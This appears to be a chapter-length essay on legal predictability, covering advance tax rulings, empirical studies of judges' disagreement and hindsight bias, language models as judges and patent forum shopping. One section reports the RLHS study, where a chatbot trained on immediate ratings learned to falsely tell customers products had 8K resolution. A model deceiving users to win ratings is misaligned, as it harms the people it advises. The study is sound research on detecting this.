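Someone who wants certainty before acting can sometimes ask the authority that might later challenge him. In the United States, a taxpayer can describe a planned transaction to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and request a private letter ruling. He can generally rely on the ruling if he described the facts accurately and followed the plan. Other taxpayers can't cite it as precedent. The fee can be tens of thousands of dollars, and an answer often takes months.

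An advance ruling differs from a prediction chiefly in that it binds the authority that issues it. If a predictor gives a plan a 5 percent chance of losing in court and it does lose, the user bears the loss, while a favourable letter ruling protects the taxpayer who receives it. To get one, the taxpayer must disclose his plan to the IRS, whereas a company can test 1,000 versions of a scheme on a predictor in private. If he withdraws his request because the answer looks unfavourable, the IRS may alert the officials who examine his returns.

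The procedure is also unavailable where people who plan around the law would most like to use it. The IRS announced in 2010 that it would not issue letter rulings on whether the economic substance doctrine was relevant to a transaction or whether a transaction met the doctrine's conditions. Liberty Global therefore could not have obtained a ruling on the question that later decided its case. The refusal is understandable, because a ruling that approved one scheme would show others how close to the limit they could go.

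Sweden goes further by letting a court settle what a tax statute means for a planned transaction before anyone carries it out. The Council for Advance Tax Rulings answers questions about such plans, and the parties can appeal its answers to the Supreme Administrative Court. However, the court works from the facts the applicant supplies, and the ruling protects the applicant only if those facts turn out to be true.

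### Limits on profiling judges

In 2019, France made it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to reuse the identities of judges and court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional practices. The Constitutional Council upheld the ban, reasoning that profiling judges could lead people to pressure them and to choose courts strategically. People may still predict a ruling from the facts and the law. Researchers may also study differences between judges if they hide the judges' identities, as *The Judge Variable* (2025) did by using pseudonyms for judges in French custody appeals.

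Stiglitz proposes a milder approach for the United States, in which courts make prediction easier or harder by changing when and what they disclose, since predictors learn from what courts publish. Federal appeals courts usually decide cases in panels of three judges. The one in Washington names the panel about two months before argument, partly in the hope that some parties will settle, while three others name it only on the morning of argument. Courts could also issue unsigned opinions or publish no dissents, as the Court of Justice of the European Union does. Stiglitz thinks the best amount of predictability is between none and total, but offers no way to measure it.

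These measures hide different things. A predictor that doesn't know which judges will hear a case has to rely more on the facts and the law, which helps an agent trying to obey the law but hinders one looking for a lenient judge. Withholding a court's reasons would harm both agents, and Stiglitz rejects it. Courts can still explain their rulings just as fully in unsigned opinions.

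## How much judges disagree, and how much of it is politics

Hiding the name of the judge who will hear a case matters only if another judge might have decided it differently. Judges' records alone can't show this, because a judge who rejects most claims may have received weaker ones. If a court assigns cases at random, the judges' caseloads become more similar as they grow, so a large, lasting difference in results must come from the judges.

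Luck still produces some differences. If two judges each hear 100 claims and would each grant 30 percent in the long run, their actual rates will differ by more than about 13 percentage points only one time in 20.

The gap between two judges' grant rates also shows only the minimum amount they disagree. If one judge grants 5 percent of claims and another grants 88 percent of similar claims, they would decide at least 83 claims in 100 differently. Two judges who each grant 40 percent might agree on every claim, or they might grant entirely different ones and disagree on 80 in 100.

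### Disagreement that a planner can use

Disagreement among judges is easier to exploit when each judge's ruling is predictable. Suppose two courts each have ten judges and reject a particular tax scheme half the time. In the first court, each judge accepts or rejects the scheme at random, with equal probability. In the second, five judges always accept it and five always reject it. A tax planner stands to gain 100 from the scheme, but he knows it will be challenged and must give up the gain if he loses. With a randomly assigned judge, he can expect to keep 50 in either court. If he could choose his judge, he would still expect 50 in the first court but would keep all 100 in the second.

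Judges may also disagree, as the majority and Judge Eid did in *Liberty Global*, because the law leaves a question open and good arguments support more than one answer. A planner who knows how each judge answers such a question can use that knowledge just as he could use a judge's prejudice. Evidence that judges lean one way or another therefore doesn't show that any of them is judging badly.

### Asylum claims

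The largest differences are in American immigration courts, which decide whether people who fear persecution at home may stay. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) analysed about 140,000 decisions that 225 immigration judges made between 2000 and 2004. Within each court, administrators assigned nearly all cases without regard to their merits. The study also compared how judges in the same court ruled on applicants from the same country, to make the cases more alike. The table gives the percentage of claims granted.

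| Court and applicants | Lowest judge | Court average | Highest judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miami, Colombians | 5 | 30 | 88 |
| Los Angeles, Chinese | 9 | 36 | 81 |
| New York, Albanians | 5 | 67 | 96 |
| San Francisco, Indians | 3 | 52 | 84 |

In Los Angeles, the two judges at the extremes heard 117 and 118 Chinese cases, far too many for luck to explain the 72-point gap between them. The judges' leanings were stable, and a lawyer who knew which judge was assigned could have predicted many results without reading the file.

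Differences between cities are harder to interpret. Chinese applicants won 7 percent of their cases in Atlanta and 76 percent in Orlando. The applicant's address decides which court hears the case, so the two courts may have received different kinds of claims, but Ramji-Nogales and her co-authors knew of no reason why Orlando would attract so many more genuine refugees.

They also studied the asylum officers who decide many claims before a court sees them, but their measure of inconsistency exaggerates some contrasts between offices. They called an officer an outlier if his grant rate was more than 50 percent above or below his office's average. In one regional office, which granted 15 percent of Chinese claims, 60 percent of officers were outliers. In another, which granted 72 percent, only about 7 percent were. But an officer in the first office could be an outlier by granting more than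 22.5 percent of claims, while an officer in the second could not be an outlier on the high side without granting more than 108 percent. The researchers also included officers with as few as 25 Chinese cases. In the first office, an officer with 25 cases and no tendency to grant more or fewer claims than average would have counted as an outlier by chance about one time in four.

Luck can't account for the extremes, however. One officer in the first office decided 273 Chinese cases and granted none.

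Some groups of adjudicators were much more consistent. None of the judges that the study counted in Baltimore (four) or Orlando (four) was an outlier from their court's average. No officer was an outlier in an office that decided many Ethiopian claims, though its average was also 72 percent.

Politics explains little of this, as far as the study could tell. The attorney general appoints immigration judges, and the researchers tested whether grant rates depended on the party of the president in office when a judge was appointed. They left the results out of the article because the important ones were not statistically significant. Grant rates were related to the judge's gender and previous work, and to whether the applicant had a lawyer. Applicants with a lawyer won 45.6 percent of their cases, and those without one won 16.3 percent, though some of that gap may arise because lawyers choose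 stronger cases.

Grant rates alone can't separate bias from reasonable disagreement. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues point out that a judge far from the average may be the one who decides fairly. At one asylum office that was otherwise fairly consistent, officers' grant rates for Indian claims ranged from 3 to 88 percent, and the researchers suggest that these officers may have disagreed about how much persecution or fraud there was. Informed people can differ on that, but perhaps not enough to explain an 85-point gap. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Repairing the U.S. asylum system*, immigration law scholar Stephen Legomsky warned against drastic responses to the findings and argued that people sometimes have to accept inconsistency. Ramji-Nogales and her co-authors didn't want quotas either, and recommended better training and stronger appeals.

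### Prison sentences

Party makes a measurable but much smaller difference in federal criminal sentencing. Cohen and Yang (2019), in *Judicial Politics and Sentencing Decisions*, linked 546,916 defendants sentenced between 1999 and 2015 to 1,398 judges and measured each judge's politics by the party of the appointing president. Many federal courts assign criminal cases at random. Cohen and Yang checked this and found no sign that defendants' race, sex, age or other characteristics predicted which party's appointee they got within a court.

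Republican appointees gave sentences about 2.4 months longer than Democratic appointees in the same court gave to similar defendants. The average sentence was 59 months, so this is a difference of 4 percent. The parties differed more in how they treated particular groups. Democratic appointees sentenced black defendants to about 4.6 months more than similar defendants of other races, and Republican appointees to about 7.6 months more. The effect of party on the racial gap is the difference between these gaps:

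7.6 − 4.6 = 3.0 months.

Both groups gave women shorter sentences than similar men, by 11.8 months among Democratic appointees and 13.8 among Republican appointees.

The effect on the racial gap was clear for only one kind of crime. In the table, an estimate smaller than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

| Offence | Party effect on the racial gap, in months | Standard error |
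|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 3.9 | 0.6 |
| Property | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Violent | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Immigration | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| White-collar | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Firearms | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Sex offences | −0.4 | 5.8 |

The estimates for violent and sexual offences are too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect, but those for white-collar crime rule out an effect much above a month.

The estimate of 3.0 months also depends on which defendants are counted as similar. Federal guidelines score the seriousness of each offence on a scale of 43 levels, but judges influence the score when they decide facts such as the weight of drugs involved, so Cohen and Yang left the score out of their main comparison. When they included it, the effect of party on the racial gap fell to 1.6 months. They could also match only about half of all federal cases to a judge, and the matched cases were more serious than average.

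More discretion seems to increase disagreement. Cohen and Yang cite earlier research finding that the difference between two typical judges fell from 17 percent of the average sentence to 11 percent after the federal sentencing guidelines took effect in 1987. The guidelines were binding until 2005, when the Supreme Court made them advisory in *United States v. Booker*. After that, the difference in the racial sentencing gap between Republican and Democratic appointees grew from 2.4 months to 4.7. An increase that large would arise by chance about 8 percent of the time. The difference grew because Democratic appointees narrowed their racial gap, while Republican appointees did not widen theirs. Party differences were smaller among more experienced judges.

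Knowing which judge was sentencing would have helped little in predicting the sentence. The offence, the defendant's record and background, the court and a few facts about the judge explained 42.7 percent of the variation in sentence length. Adding a separate average for each judge raised this only to 43.6 percent. Judges may still react differently to particular facts, which these averages don't show. Prosecutors can use such differences because they know who the judge is when they bargain over charges and pleas. Over 95 percent of federal convictions come from guilty pleas.

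### Votes on appeals panels

Because federal appeals judges usually sit in threes, researchers can also study how they influence one another. In 1997 Richard Revesz, a law professor, studied challenges to environmental regulations in the federal appeals court in Washington. Republican appointees voted more often than Democratic appointees to strike rules down when industry challenged the agency's procedure, and Democratic appointees did so more often when environmental groups sued. Judges were also more likely to vote against a rule when at least two members of the panel came from the party likely to dislike it. Harry Edwards, the court's chief judge, called Revesz's interpretations "bogus" and said that law and collegial discussion decided cases.

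*Are Judges Political?* (2006), by Cass Sunstein and three colleagues, found similar patterns in a much larger set of published appeals decisions. Democratic appointees voted for the result usually considered liberal about 52 percent of the time, and Republican appointees about 40 percent. In most fields, judges voted more in line with their own party when the other judges on the panel shared it. In abortion and death penalty cases, judges' votes depended on their party but hardly on who sat with them. The researchers found no clear party difference in criminal appeals, disputes over the limits of federal power, or claims that the government had taken private property without paying for it.

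A 12-point gap is large enough for the choice of judge to matter, but most votes would be the same whichever party the judge came from. The gap probably overstates how much party matters to the law as a whole, because people tend to settle disputes with obvious answers, so published appeals contain a higher share of open questions. On an open question, a judge's political outlook may be part of a reasonable view about what a statute is for. Hand and the Board of Tax Appeals, for example, disagreed about how to read a tax statute, and their disagreement can be explained without bias.

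### The parole board and the food break

The same judge might also decide similar cases differently at different times. The best-known evidence comes from Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso (2011), who studied about 1,100 rulings by Israeli judges on requests from prisoners, mostly for parole. The judges granted about 65 percent of requests at the start of each session and almost none by the end. After a food break, the rate returned to about 65 percent. The researchers suggested that making repeated decisions tired the judges, who then chose the easier answer, which was to refuse.

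The finding became a standard illustration of irrational judging, and Psyche's *A lawyer’s view of irrelevant influences in the courtroom* lists food breaks as one such influence. But the order of the cases lacked the randomness that makes the asylum and sentencing studies persuasive. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied in the same year that the board tried to finish all the prisoners from one prison before a break, and usually heard those without lawyers last. Prisoners without lawyers win less often at any time of day. Danziger and his co-authors answered that the pattern remained after they accounted for legal representation.

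Andreas Glöckner raised a different problem in 2016. Favourable rulings took about seven minutes and refusals about five. If a judge has six minutes left before lunch and can guess from the file how long each case will take, he will start only cases he can finish, and most of those will end in refusal. The grant rate then drops just before the break, even though he decides every case as he would have in the morning. Glöckner's simulations showed that this could produce much of the decline.

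Grants did become rarer towards the end of a session, and tiredness may have contributed, though nobody can tell how much from these data. Given these objections, the data are poor evidence that a hungry judge would refuse a prisoner he would otherwise have released.

### Precedent and sympathy in the laboratory

In an experiment reported in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes each to decide the same appeal, adapted from a real case before an international tribunal. They independently varied a weak precedent and legally irrelevant facts that made the defendant more or less sympathetic. Law professors they surveyed expected the precedent to matter more.

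The precedent had no detectable effect on whether judges upheld the decision, but the defendant's character changed the rate at which they upheld it by 45 percentage points. The judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy and didn't mention the defendant's personal characteristics, so a lawyer who relied on those reasons to plan the next case would have prepared the wrong argument.

With about 16 judges for each defendant, the true difference could plausibly be from about 15 to 75 points. The experiment could also easily have missed a moderate effect of precedent. In *Judges in the Lab*, Spamann et al. (2021) gave a similar appeal to 299 judges in seven countries and again found no effect of precedent. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges a car accident case. They found no effect of sympathy, and at best weak evidence that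 the law affected the decisions or that rules constrained judges more than standards did. Sympathy may therefore matter for a war crimes defendant but not in an ordinary claim for damages. The weak influence of law is more consistent across the studies than the effect of sympathy, but the judges each decided a single case alone, in under an hour, with no prospect of an appeal.

*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (2024) compared 31 of the judges with 91 students from elite law schools. Unlike the judges, the students followed the law and disregarded sympathy.

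### Language models as judges

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the war crimes appeal to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024. Precedent strongly affected its decisions and sympathy did not, as with the students. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make it decide more like the professional judges, but none worked.

In a lecture in April 2026, Eric Posner described another experiment, on which jurisdiction's law should govern a dispute. According to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, human judges were inconsistent and sometimes made mistakes, while the models applied the rules consistently and without error. Posner suggested that models learn the "official story" from published opinions, which leave out other influences on the judge's decision. He doubted that this made them better judges, and asked whether anyone would want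 law students on the bench.

In *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025), Jonathan Choi had each of five legal questions reworded 2,000 times and found that the models' answers changed with the wording. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) reports that these changes differed across models, training methods and ways of extracting an answer. It tested more questions and also found the models unstable, and it found them out of step with human judgements.

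Posner and Saran's result and Choi's can both be correct, although Kolt cites Choi as a counterweight to Posner and Saran. Posner and Saran changed the legally important facts and tested whether the decision changed accordingly. Choi tested whether the decision stayed the same when the same question was worded differently. A model could follow precedent whenever a case is presented in one way and still change its answer when the case is rephrased.

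Variation of this kind looks random across 2,000 paraphrases, but a litigant with access to the model that will decide his case could exploit it by searching for a version of his brief that wins, much as an agent can search for a favourable prediction. He can't test a human judge's mood in advance.

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) reports a more favourable result from criminal sentencing. It used the judges' average sentence as a benchmark, because nobody knows the correct one, and every model came closer to that average than the judges themselves did. The paper's inference that well-prompted models can sentence more accurately is too strong, because a program that always printed the average would have scored perfectly. If the judges as a group were too harsh on some defendants, a model close to their average would be too harsh as well.

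Grimmelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, object that a persuasive opinion doesn't prove that a principled process produced it. Posner similarly said that a model's stated reasons may not be what motivated its decision. The war crimes experiment raises the same doubt about human judges, so the objection separates models from judges less clearly than it first seems to. But human judges differ from one another, and random assignment keeps a litigant from knowing in advance which way the judge will lean. If every court used the same model, the outcomes of similar cases would no longer depend on which judge was assigned. But any lean in the model would apply everywhere, and a planner could exploit it without having to choose a judge.

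## How knowing the outcome distorts later judgment

Judges who agree can still share a mistake, and one likely source is that they all know the outcome. Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, once something has happened, that it was easier to foresee than it was. Outcome bias is the tendency to think worse of a decision because it turned out badly, even when the odds were clear at the time.

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated hindsight bias in 1975. In one experiment, people read about an obscure war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told different groups that it had ended in different ways. People tended to think the ending they were told had been the more likely one all along. They also overestimated what they would have known without being told.

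Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated outcome bias in 1988. They described a doctor's decision to perform a heart operation that kills 8 percent of patients, and people rated the decision lower if the patient died. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), a paper on trust in automation, explains that such experiments keep the odds constant so that the outcome is the only new information and any change in the rating must come from it.

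In 2004, Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues combined 95 studies of hindsight bias and found an average effect of about 0.39 standard deviations. With an effect that size, a typical person who knows the outcome thinks it was more foreseeable than do about 65 percent of people who don't know it. Teams that included the psychologist Gilad Feldman repeated Fischhoff's work in 2021 and Baron and Hershey's in 2023, and found both effects again.

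Hindsight bias matters in court because, as Roese and Vohs (2012) note, the law of many countries allows courts to judge a defendant only on what he could reasonably have known when he acted. Bernstein (2016) gives the example of six Italian scientists and a former official who met in L'Aquila on 31 March 2009 to discuss the chance of a major earthquake. One struck six days later and killed about 300 people. A court convicted all seven of manslaughter in 2012, and an appeals court acquitted the scientists two years later. Prosecutors said the offence was to reassure the public, not to fail to predict the earthquake, but knowing that a disaster followed also makes a reassurance seem worse.

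### A flood that had or had not happened

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested the effect in a negligence case, where a person who causes harm by not taking reasonable care has to pay for it. Learned Hand, who wrote the appeals court's opinion in Gregory's case, later expressed reasonable care as a formula. A person is negligent if he omits a precaution whose burden B is less than the probability of harm P multiplied by the loss L:

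B < P × L.

P is the probability as it appeared before the accident, so a court has to estimate it while knowing that the accident happened.

In the experiment, 76 Stanford students followed a half-hour recording about a new drawbridge in Duluth. Keeping an operator there all winter would cost the city $100,000 a year and prevent a flood that would cost $1 million, so hiring one was worthwhile only if the annual chance of a flood was above 10 percent. Some students acted as a planning committee deciding whether to hire the operator. Others acted as jurors in a case where the city had decided not to hire one and a flood had damaged a bakery. The witnesses gave almost identical evidence in both versions, and the judge told the jurors to consider only what the city had known at the time.

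Of the committee members, 24 percent (6 of 25) would have hired the operator, but 57 percent of the jurors (29 of 51) held the city liable for not hiring the operator. Because the groups were small, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 55 percentage points. For about half the jurors, the judge added that "hindsight vision is always 20/20" and asked them to think of ways events could have gone differently. This had no detectable effect. Among these jurors, 56 percent found the city liable, compared with 58 percent of the others.

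The experiment left out the rule that a plaintiff has to prove her case, which may have exaggerated the gap, and the jurors decided alone instead of deliberating. It is also unclear which bias produced the gap. Students who reached the same decision gave similar probabilities of a flood whether or not they knew one had happened. Some may have first decided whether the city was to blame and then picked a probability above or below 10 percent to match, which would be closer to outcome bias.

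### Judges who knew the result

Judges have more practice than students at setting information aside. In *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich tested 167 federal magistrate judges for several common errors of judgment. To test for hindsight bias, they described a prisoner's appeal against a penalty that a trial judge had imposed for filing a baseless lawsuit. They told each magistrate one of three outcomes of the appeal, chosen at random, and asked which of the three had been most likely given the facts. The table shows the percentage who chose each outcome.

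| What the magistrates heard | Chose "lesser penalty" | Chose "affirmed" | Chose "vacated" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The court ordered a lesser penalty | 39 | 40 | 21 |
| The court affirmed the penalty | 7 | 82 | 11 |
| The court vacated the penalty | 20 | 28 | 52 |

If the reported result had made no difference, the rows would be roughly the same. Some adjustment may have been reasonable, because an appeals court's decision is evidence of how such courts think. But a shift from 28 or 40 percent to 82 percent seems too large for that alone to explain.

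Hindsight has also affected judges' views of negligence. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises an experiment in which 84 German judges assessed a case with or without knowing the outcome. They had at most eight years of experience, so the result may not apply to more experienced judges.

Judges did much better on police searches. American police generally need probable cause, meaning good reason to expect evidence of a crime, before they search a car. A judge may rule on probable cause before the search, when an officer asks for a warrant, or afterwards, when a defendant asks the court to exclude what the police found. In *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information*, Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski described an officer who thought he smelled burnt methamphetamine near a parked BMW. Of the judges deciding whether to issue a warrant, 23.9 percent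 found probable cause. Other judges learned that the officer had searched the boot and found ten pounds of the drug and a gun used in a murder that day. Of these, 27.7 percent found probable cause, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

*Probable Cause, Probability, and Hindsight* (Rachlinski, Guthrie and Wistrich, 2011) reports three experiments with 900 judges. Knowing what a search had found distorted the judges' estimates of what it was likely to find, but it did not change their rulings. *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2017) suggests that judges decide these cases by consulting precedent rather than estimating probabilities. If so, detailed rules protect judges from hindsight better than a standard such as reasonable care does.

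The protection may not extend to people without that training. In a 1989 experiment by Jonathan Casper and colleagues, students and people called for jury duty sympathised more with a man suing the police over a search if the search had found nothing. *Search and Reflect* (Marshall, Brank and Groscup, 2024) also reports that participants were more likely to find probable cause once they knew what a search had produced.

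### How the law limits hindsight

Since warning jurors seems to do little, the law mostly restricts what they and judges may decide or see.

The business judgment rule gives company directors the strongest protection. Suppose a board buys a rival firm, the purchase fails, and a shareholder sues. An American court presumes that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and believed the purchase would benefit the company. The shareholder has to rebut this, for example by showing that a director stood to gain personally or that the board was grossly careless in gathering information. If she can't, the court rejects her claim without asking whether the purchase was wise.

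In medical cases, courts have traditionally asked whether a doctor followed the customary practice of the profession. Other doctors developed that practice without knowing what would happen to this patient, so the outcome can't affect the standard. In other negligence cases, custom is usually only evidence of reasonable care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios, but he reasoned that a whole industry can be slow to adopt a precaution.

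If a shopkeeper mends a stair after a customer falls, jurors may conclude that he should have mended it earlier. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 407, the customer cannot use the repair to prove negligence, though she may use it for other purposes, such as showing who controlled the stair. The rule also avoids discouraging repairs. It works best with a jury that never hears about the repair, because a judge sitting alone has to look at evidence before excluding it. Rachlinski and Wistrich describe a 1994 experiment in which judges took a later repair into account even though they knew it was inadmissible.

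Courts can also split a trial, so that jurors decide who was at fault before they hear how badly the plaintiff was hurt. This should help, because hindsight bias tends to grow with the severity of the harm, as Bigus and Georgiou note. But the jurors still know there was an accident. To remove the bias completely, a court would have to hide the accident and present the defendant's choice as if it were still open. Kamin and Rachlinski call this unprecedented and think it would be extremely difficult.

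*A Positive Psychological Theory of Judging in Hindsight* (Rachlinski, 1998) argues that courts have adapted to hindsight bias without eliminating it. They tend to use a standard from before the event, such as custom, when a reliable one exists. Otherwise they still judge in hindsight, which makes negligence law more like strict liability, under which people pay for the harm they cause however careful they were.

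Holding a city liable for every flood is less damaging than it sounds. Suppose the true chance of a flood in Duluth is 5 percent a year. If the city must pay for every flood, its expected cost is $50,000 a year, still less than the $100,000 for an operator. It therefore makes the right choice not to hire one, although it pays for floods it had no duty to prevent.

The incentive becomes too strong when a precaution reduces a risk without removing it. Suppose a flood would cause $1 million in damage and has a 12 percent chance of happening, which an operator would halve. Hiring the operator would cost $100,000 but reduce expected damage by only $60,000. If courts always find the city negligent when it has no operator and never when it has one, going without costs the city an expected $120,000. The city will therefore hire the operator, which is the excessive spending on safety that Kamin and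 Rachlinski predicted.

The safeguards also make courts easier to game. Directors who know that a court will examine only their procedure can commission reports they don't intend to follow, and an industry that knows courts defer to custom can keep its customary precautions low-cost. Hand's ruling on the tugboats prevented the second tactic, but it also left the owners open to being judged in hindsight.

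### What an outcome can prove

A court that ignored outcomes altogether would lose useful evidence. Sanchirico (2003) argues in *Finding Error* that people discussing hindsight bias have often failed to distinguish it from the rational use of outcomes.

One of the problems that Guthrie and colleagues gave the magistrates shows the difference. A barrel falls from a warehouse and injures a passer-by. Workers there secure one barrel in 1,000 carelessly. A carelessly secured barrel breaks loose 90 percent of the time, and a properly secured one 1 percent of the time. The probability that the workers were careless, given that the barrel fell, is

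(0.001 × 0.9) ÷ (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.083.

The accident makes carelessness about 83 times more likely, but still unlikely. About 40 percent of the judges chose the correct range, and roughly as many put the probability above 75 percent. The second group was right to treat the accident as evidence but gave it far too much weight.

Judging later is therefore an advantage if the evaluator uses the outcome to learn what the actor did and what effects it had, rather than to decide what the actor should have known. These uses can be hard to separate, because an outcome is sometimes evidence of what a person knew. For example, a flood may be evidence that the river was already high that week and that the city had noticed.

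Gregory's case largely met this condition. She dissolved Averill six days after creating it, which helped the courts see her plan. They didn't have to estimate whether she could have foreseen the dissolution, because she had arranged it. The same is generally true of planned tax schemes, and hindsight is a much smaller problem in those cases than in cases about accidents.

Hindsight becomes a problem again when a court must decide whether someone could have foreseen a ruling, as the Supreme Court did in *Bouie*, the sit-in case. A judge who has just concluded that a statute means one thing may find it hard to believe that its meaning was ever unclear. The magistrates' answers about the prisoner's appeal suggest that judges overestimate how predictable a legal decision was.

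### Showing raters the consequences

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people usually rate an AI system's answer as soon as they have read it, before anyone has acted on it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that this rewards the system for making people optimistic, whether or not the advice is good. They distinguish two quantities:

- foresight value = the benefit the user expects, given what he believes after talking to the AI;
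- hindsight value = the benefit that a separate simulation predicts.

A misleading answer can raise the foresight value by changing what the user believes, but it can't raise the hindsight value if the simulation doesn't rely on the AI's claims. The method therefore simulates what happens after the user acts and shows raters the result before they give a rating.

In the main experiment, a chatbot advised a customer choosing among three products. The customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, but only the chatbot could see the products' features. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. A larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customer and supplied the ratings.

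When the simulated customer rated the chatbot immediately, the ratings rose during training while the customer's actual score fell below zero. In one example, the trained chatbot claimed that two products had 8K resolution when none did. When the simulated customer learned whether the purchase met the requirement before rating the chatbot, ratings and actual scores rose together.

Liang and colleagues then tried two trained chatbots on 200 people.

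| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating just after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the chatbots equally until they learned what they had bought. This is good evidence that later ratings can reveal deception that immediate ratings miss, though it comes from ten shopping scenarios with answers written in advance. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that one simple simulation may not capture consequences that develop over many stages.

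The method mostly uses outcomes in the right way, because the chatbot could see the products' features and a bad purchase often exposed a false claim. But when a listing left a feature unspecified, an honest chatbot could say so and still get a poor rating if the customer took the risk and was disappointed. This outcome bias matters less in training than in court, partly because nobody has to decide whether a chatbot deserved its low score. Training also combines thousands of episodes, so good and bad luck should roughly cancel out if the simulation produces outcomes at realistic rates, whereas a defendant usually has only one case.

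### Hindsight in judge models

There is little direct evidence on whether judge models show hindsight bias when they evaluate another system's decisions, but research on related problems gives some reason to expect it. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that seeing an earlier score makes a judge model's evaluation less independent, and *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) reports that complex background information can help judge models but also bias them. Neither effect is hindsight bias, but an outcome is also extra information that could influence a judge model.

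Developers could test for outcome bias with Baron and Hershey's design, by giving a judge model the same decision and odds and changing only the result. They could also split the judging between two copies of the model, which a court can hardly do with a jury. One copy would assess whether a decision was reasonable without seeing the outcome, and the other would use the outcome to assess what the decision did. The first copy's record would have to stop at the moment of decision, and somebody would have to check that its wording didn't give the result away, as the summaries of employment tribunal cases did.

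## How litigants choose courts and shape precedent

A judge's leanings are more useful to a litigant who can choose the judge. Litigants can also pick the case that tests a new argument, settle cases they are likely to lose, drop a case before a court rules against them, and present the facts as favourably as possible. The agent steering the boat in the lagoon had none of these options, because a single program scored every attempt.

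Suppose a company gains 100 from a scheme, faces a 0.5 chance of a challenge, and must pay three times the gain if it loses. If the court assigns a judge at random and the judges' average chance of ruling against the company is 0.55, the payoff formula for legal remedies gives

100 − 0.5 × 0.55 × 3 × 100 = 17.5.

If the company can choose a judge whose chance of ruling against it is only 0.3, its expected payoff is

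100 − 0.5 × 0.3 × 3 × 100 = 55.

To bring the payoff back to 17.5, the penalty would have to rise from 3 times the gain to 5.5 times.

Plaintiffs usually choose the court, so a company that waits to be sued doesn't get to. A company that expects a patent suit can sue first and ask a court to declare that it has not infringed. An American taxpayer can often choose too, by contesting a bill in the Tax Court before paying it, or by paying first and suing for a refund in a district court or the Court of Federal Claims. These routes can lead to different appeals courts, whose precedents may differ. Liberty Global paid first and sued in a district court.

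### Patent suits in Texas

Between 1990 and 2017, a patent owner could sue most companies in almost any federal district where they sold the disputed product. The Eastern District of Texas has no major city or technology firm, but it rose from outside the top ten districts for patent suits in 2003 to first place in 2007 (Klerman and Reilly, 2016, *Forum Selling*). The table shows which district was busiest at different times.

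| Period | Busiest district for patent cases | Share of new US patent cases (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Eastern District of Texas | 13 |
| 2014 | Eastern District of Texas | 28 |
| First half of 2015 | Eastern District of Texas | 44 |
| First half of 2018 | Delaware | 19.9 |
| 2021 | Western District of Texas | 24 |
| 2025 | Eastern District of Texas | 27.7 |

In the Eastern District of Texas, patent owners could choose their judge as well as the court. They selected one of the district's divisions from a drop-down menu when they filed, and the court published the share of each division's cases that each judge would get. In 2009, Judge T. John Ward received every patent case filed in the Marshall division.

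In 2011, Congress barred patent owners from suing unrelated companies in a single case. On the last day before the change, patent owners filed 50 suits against 800 defendants. Afterwards they sued companies one at a time, and the Eastern District of Texas's share of patent cases rose from 12 percent in 2011 to 23 percent in 2012.

The Supreme Court had more effect in *TC Heartland LLC v. Kraft Foods Group Brands LLC* (2017), which held that, for patent suits, an American company resides only in the state where it is incorporated. Patent owners could still sue a company wherever it had both infringed and kept a regular place of business. By the first half of 2018, the Eastern District of Texas's share of patent suits had fallen to 11.8 percent, according to Managing IP's *Half-year data reveals how far Eastern District of Texas has fallen* (2018). Delaware, where many companies incorporate,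 then had the largest share.

In 2018, Alan Albright, a former patent litigator, became the only district judge in Waco, in the Western District of Texas. Bloomberg's *West Texas Still Tops Patent Venues, Even After Cases Randomized* (2022) reports that he encouraged patent owners to file there and adopted rules that moved their cases quickly to trial. The law firm Goodwin (2022) found that the district's share of the country's patent cases grew from 3 percent in 2018 to 24 percent in 2021, including the 23 percent that Albright handled.

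On 25 July 2022, the district's chief judge ordered that new patent cases filed in Waco be randomly assigned among 12 judges, according to Akin Gump's *New Patent Cases Filed in Waco Will Be Randomly Assigned* (2022). Bloomberg Law's *Patent Cases Clog Texas Federal Court as Certainty Search Shifts* (2026) reports that plaintiffs moved to another busy Texas court. Unified Patents' *Patent Dispute Report* puts the Eastern District's share for 2025 at 27.7 percent. RPX's *Judge Gilstrap Was Still on Top in 2025* (2026) reports that Rodney Gilstrap, one of the Eastern District's judges, oversaw 19 percent of all new patent litigation that year.

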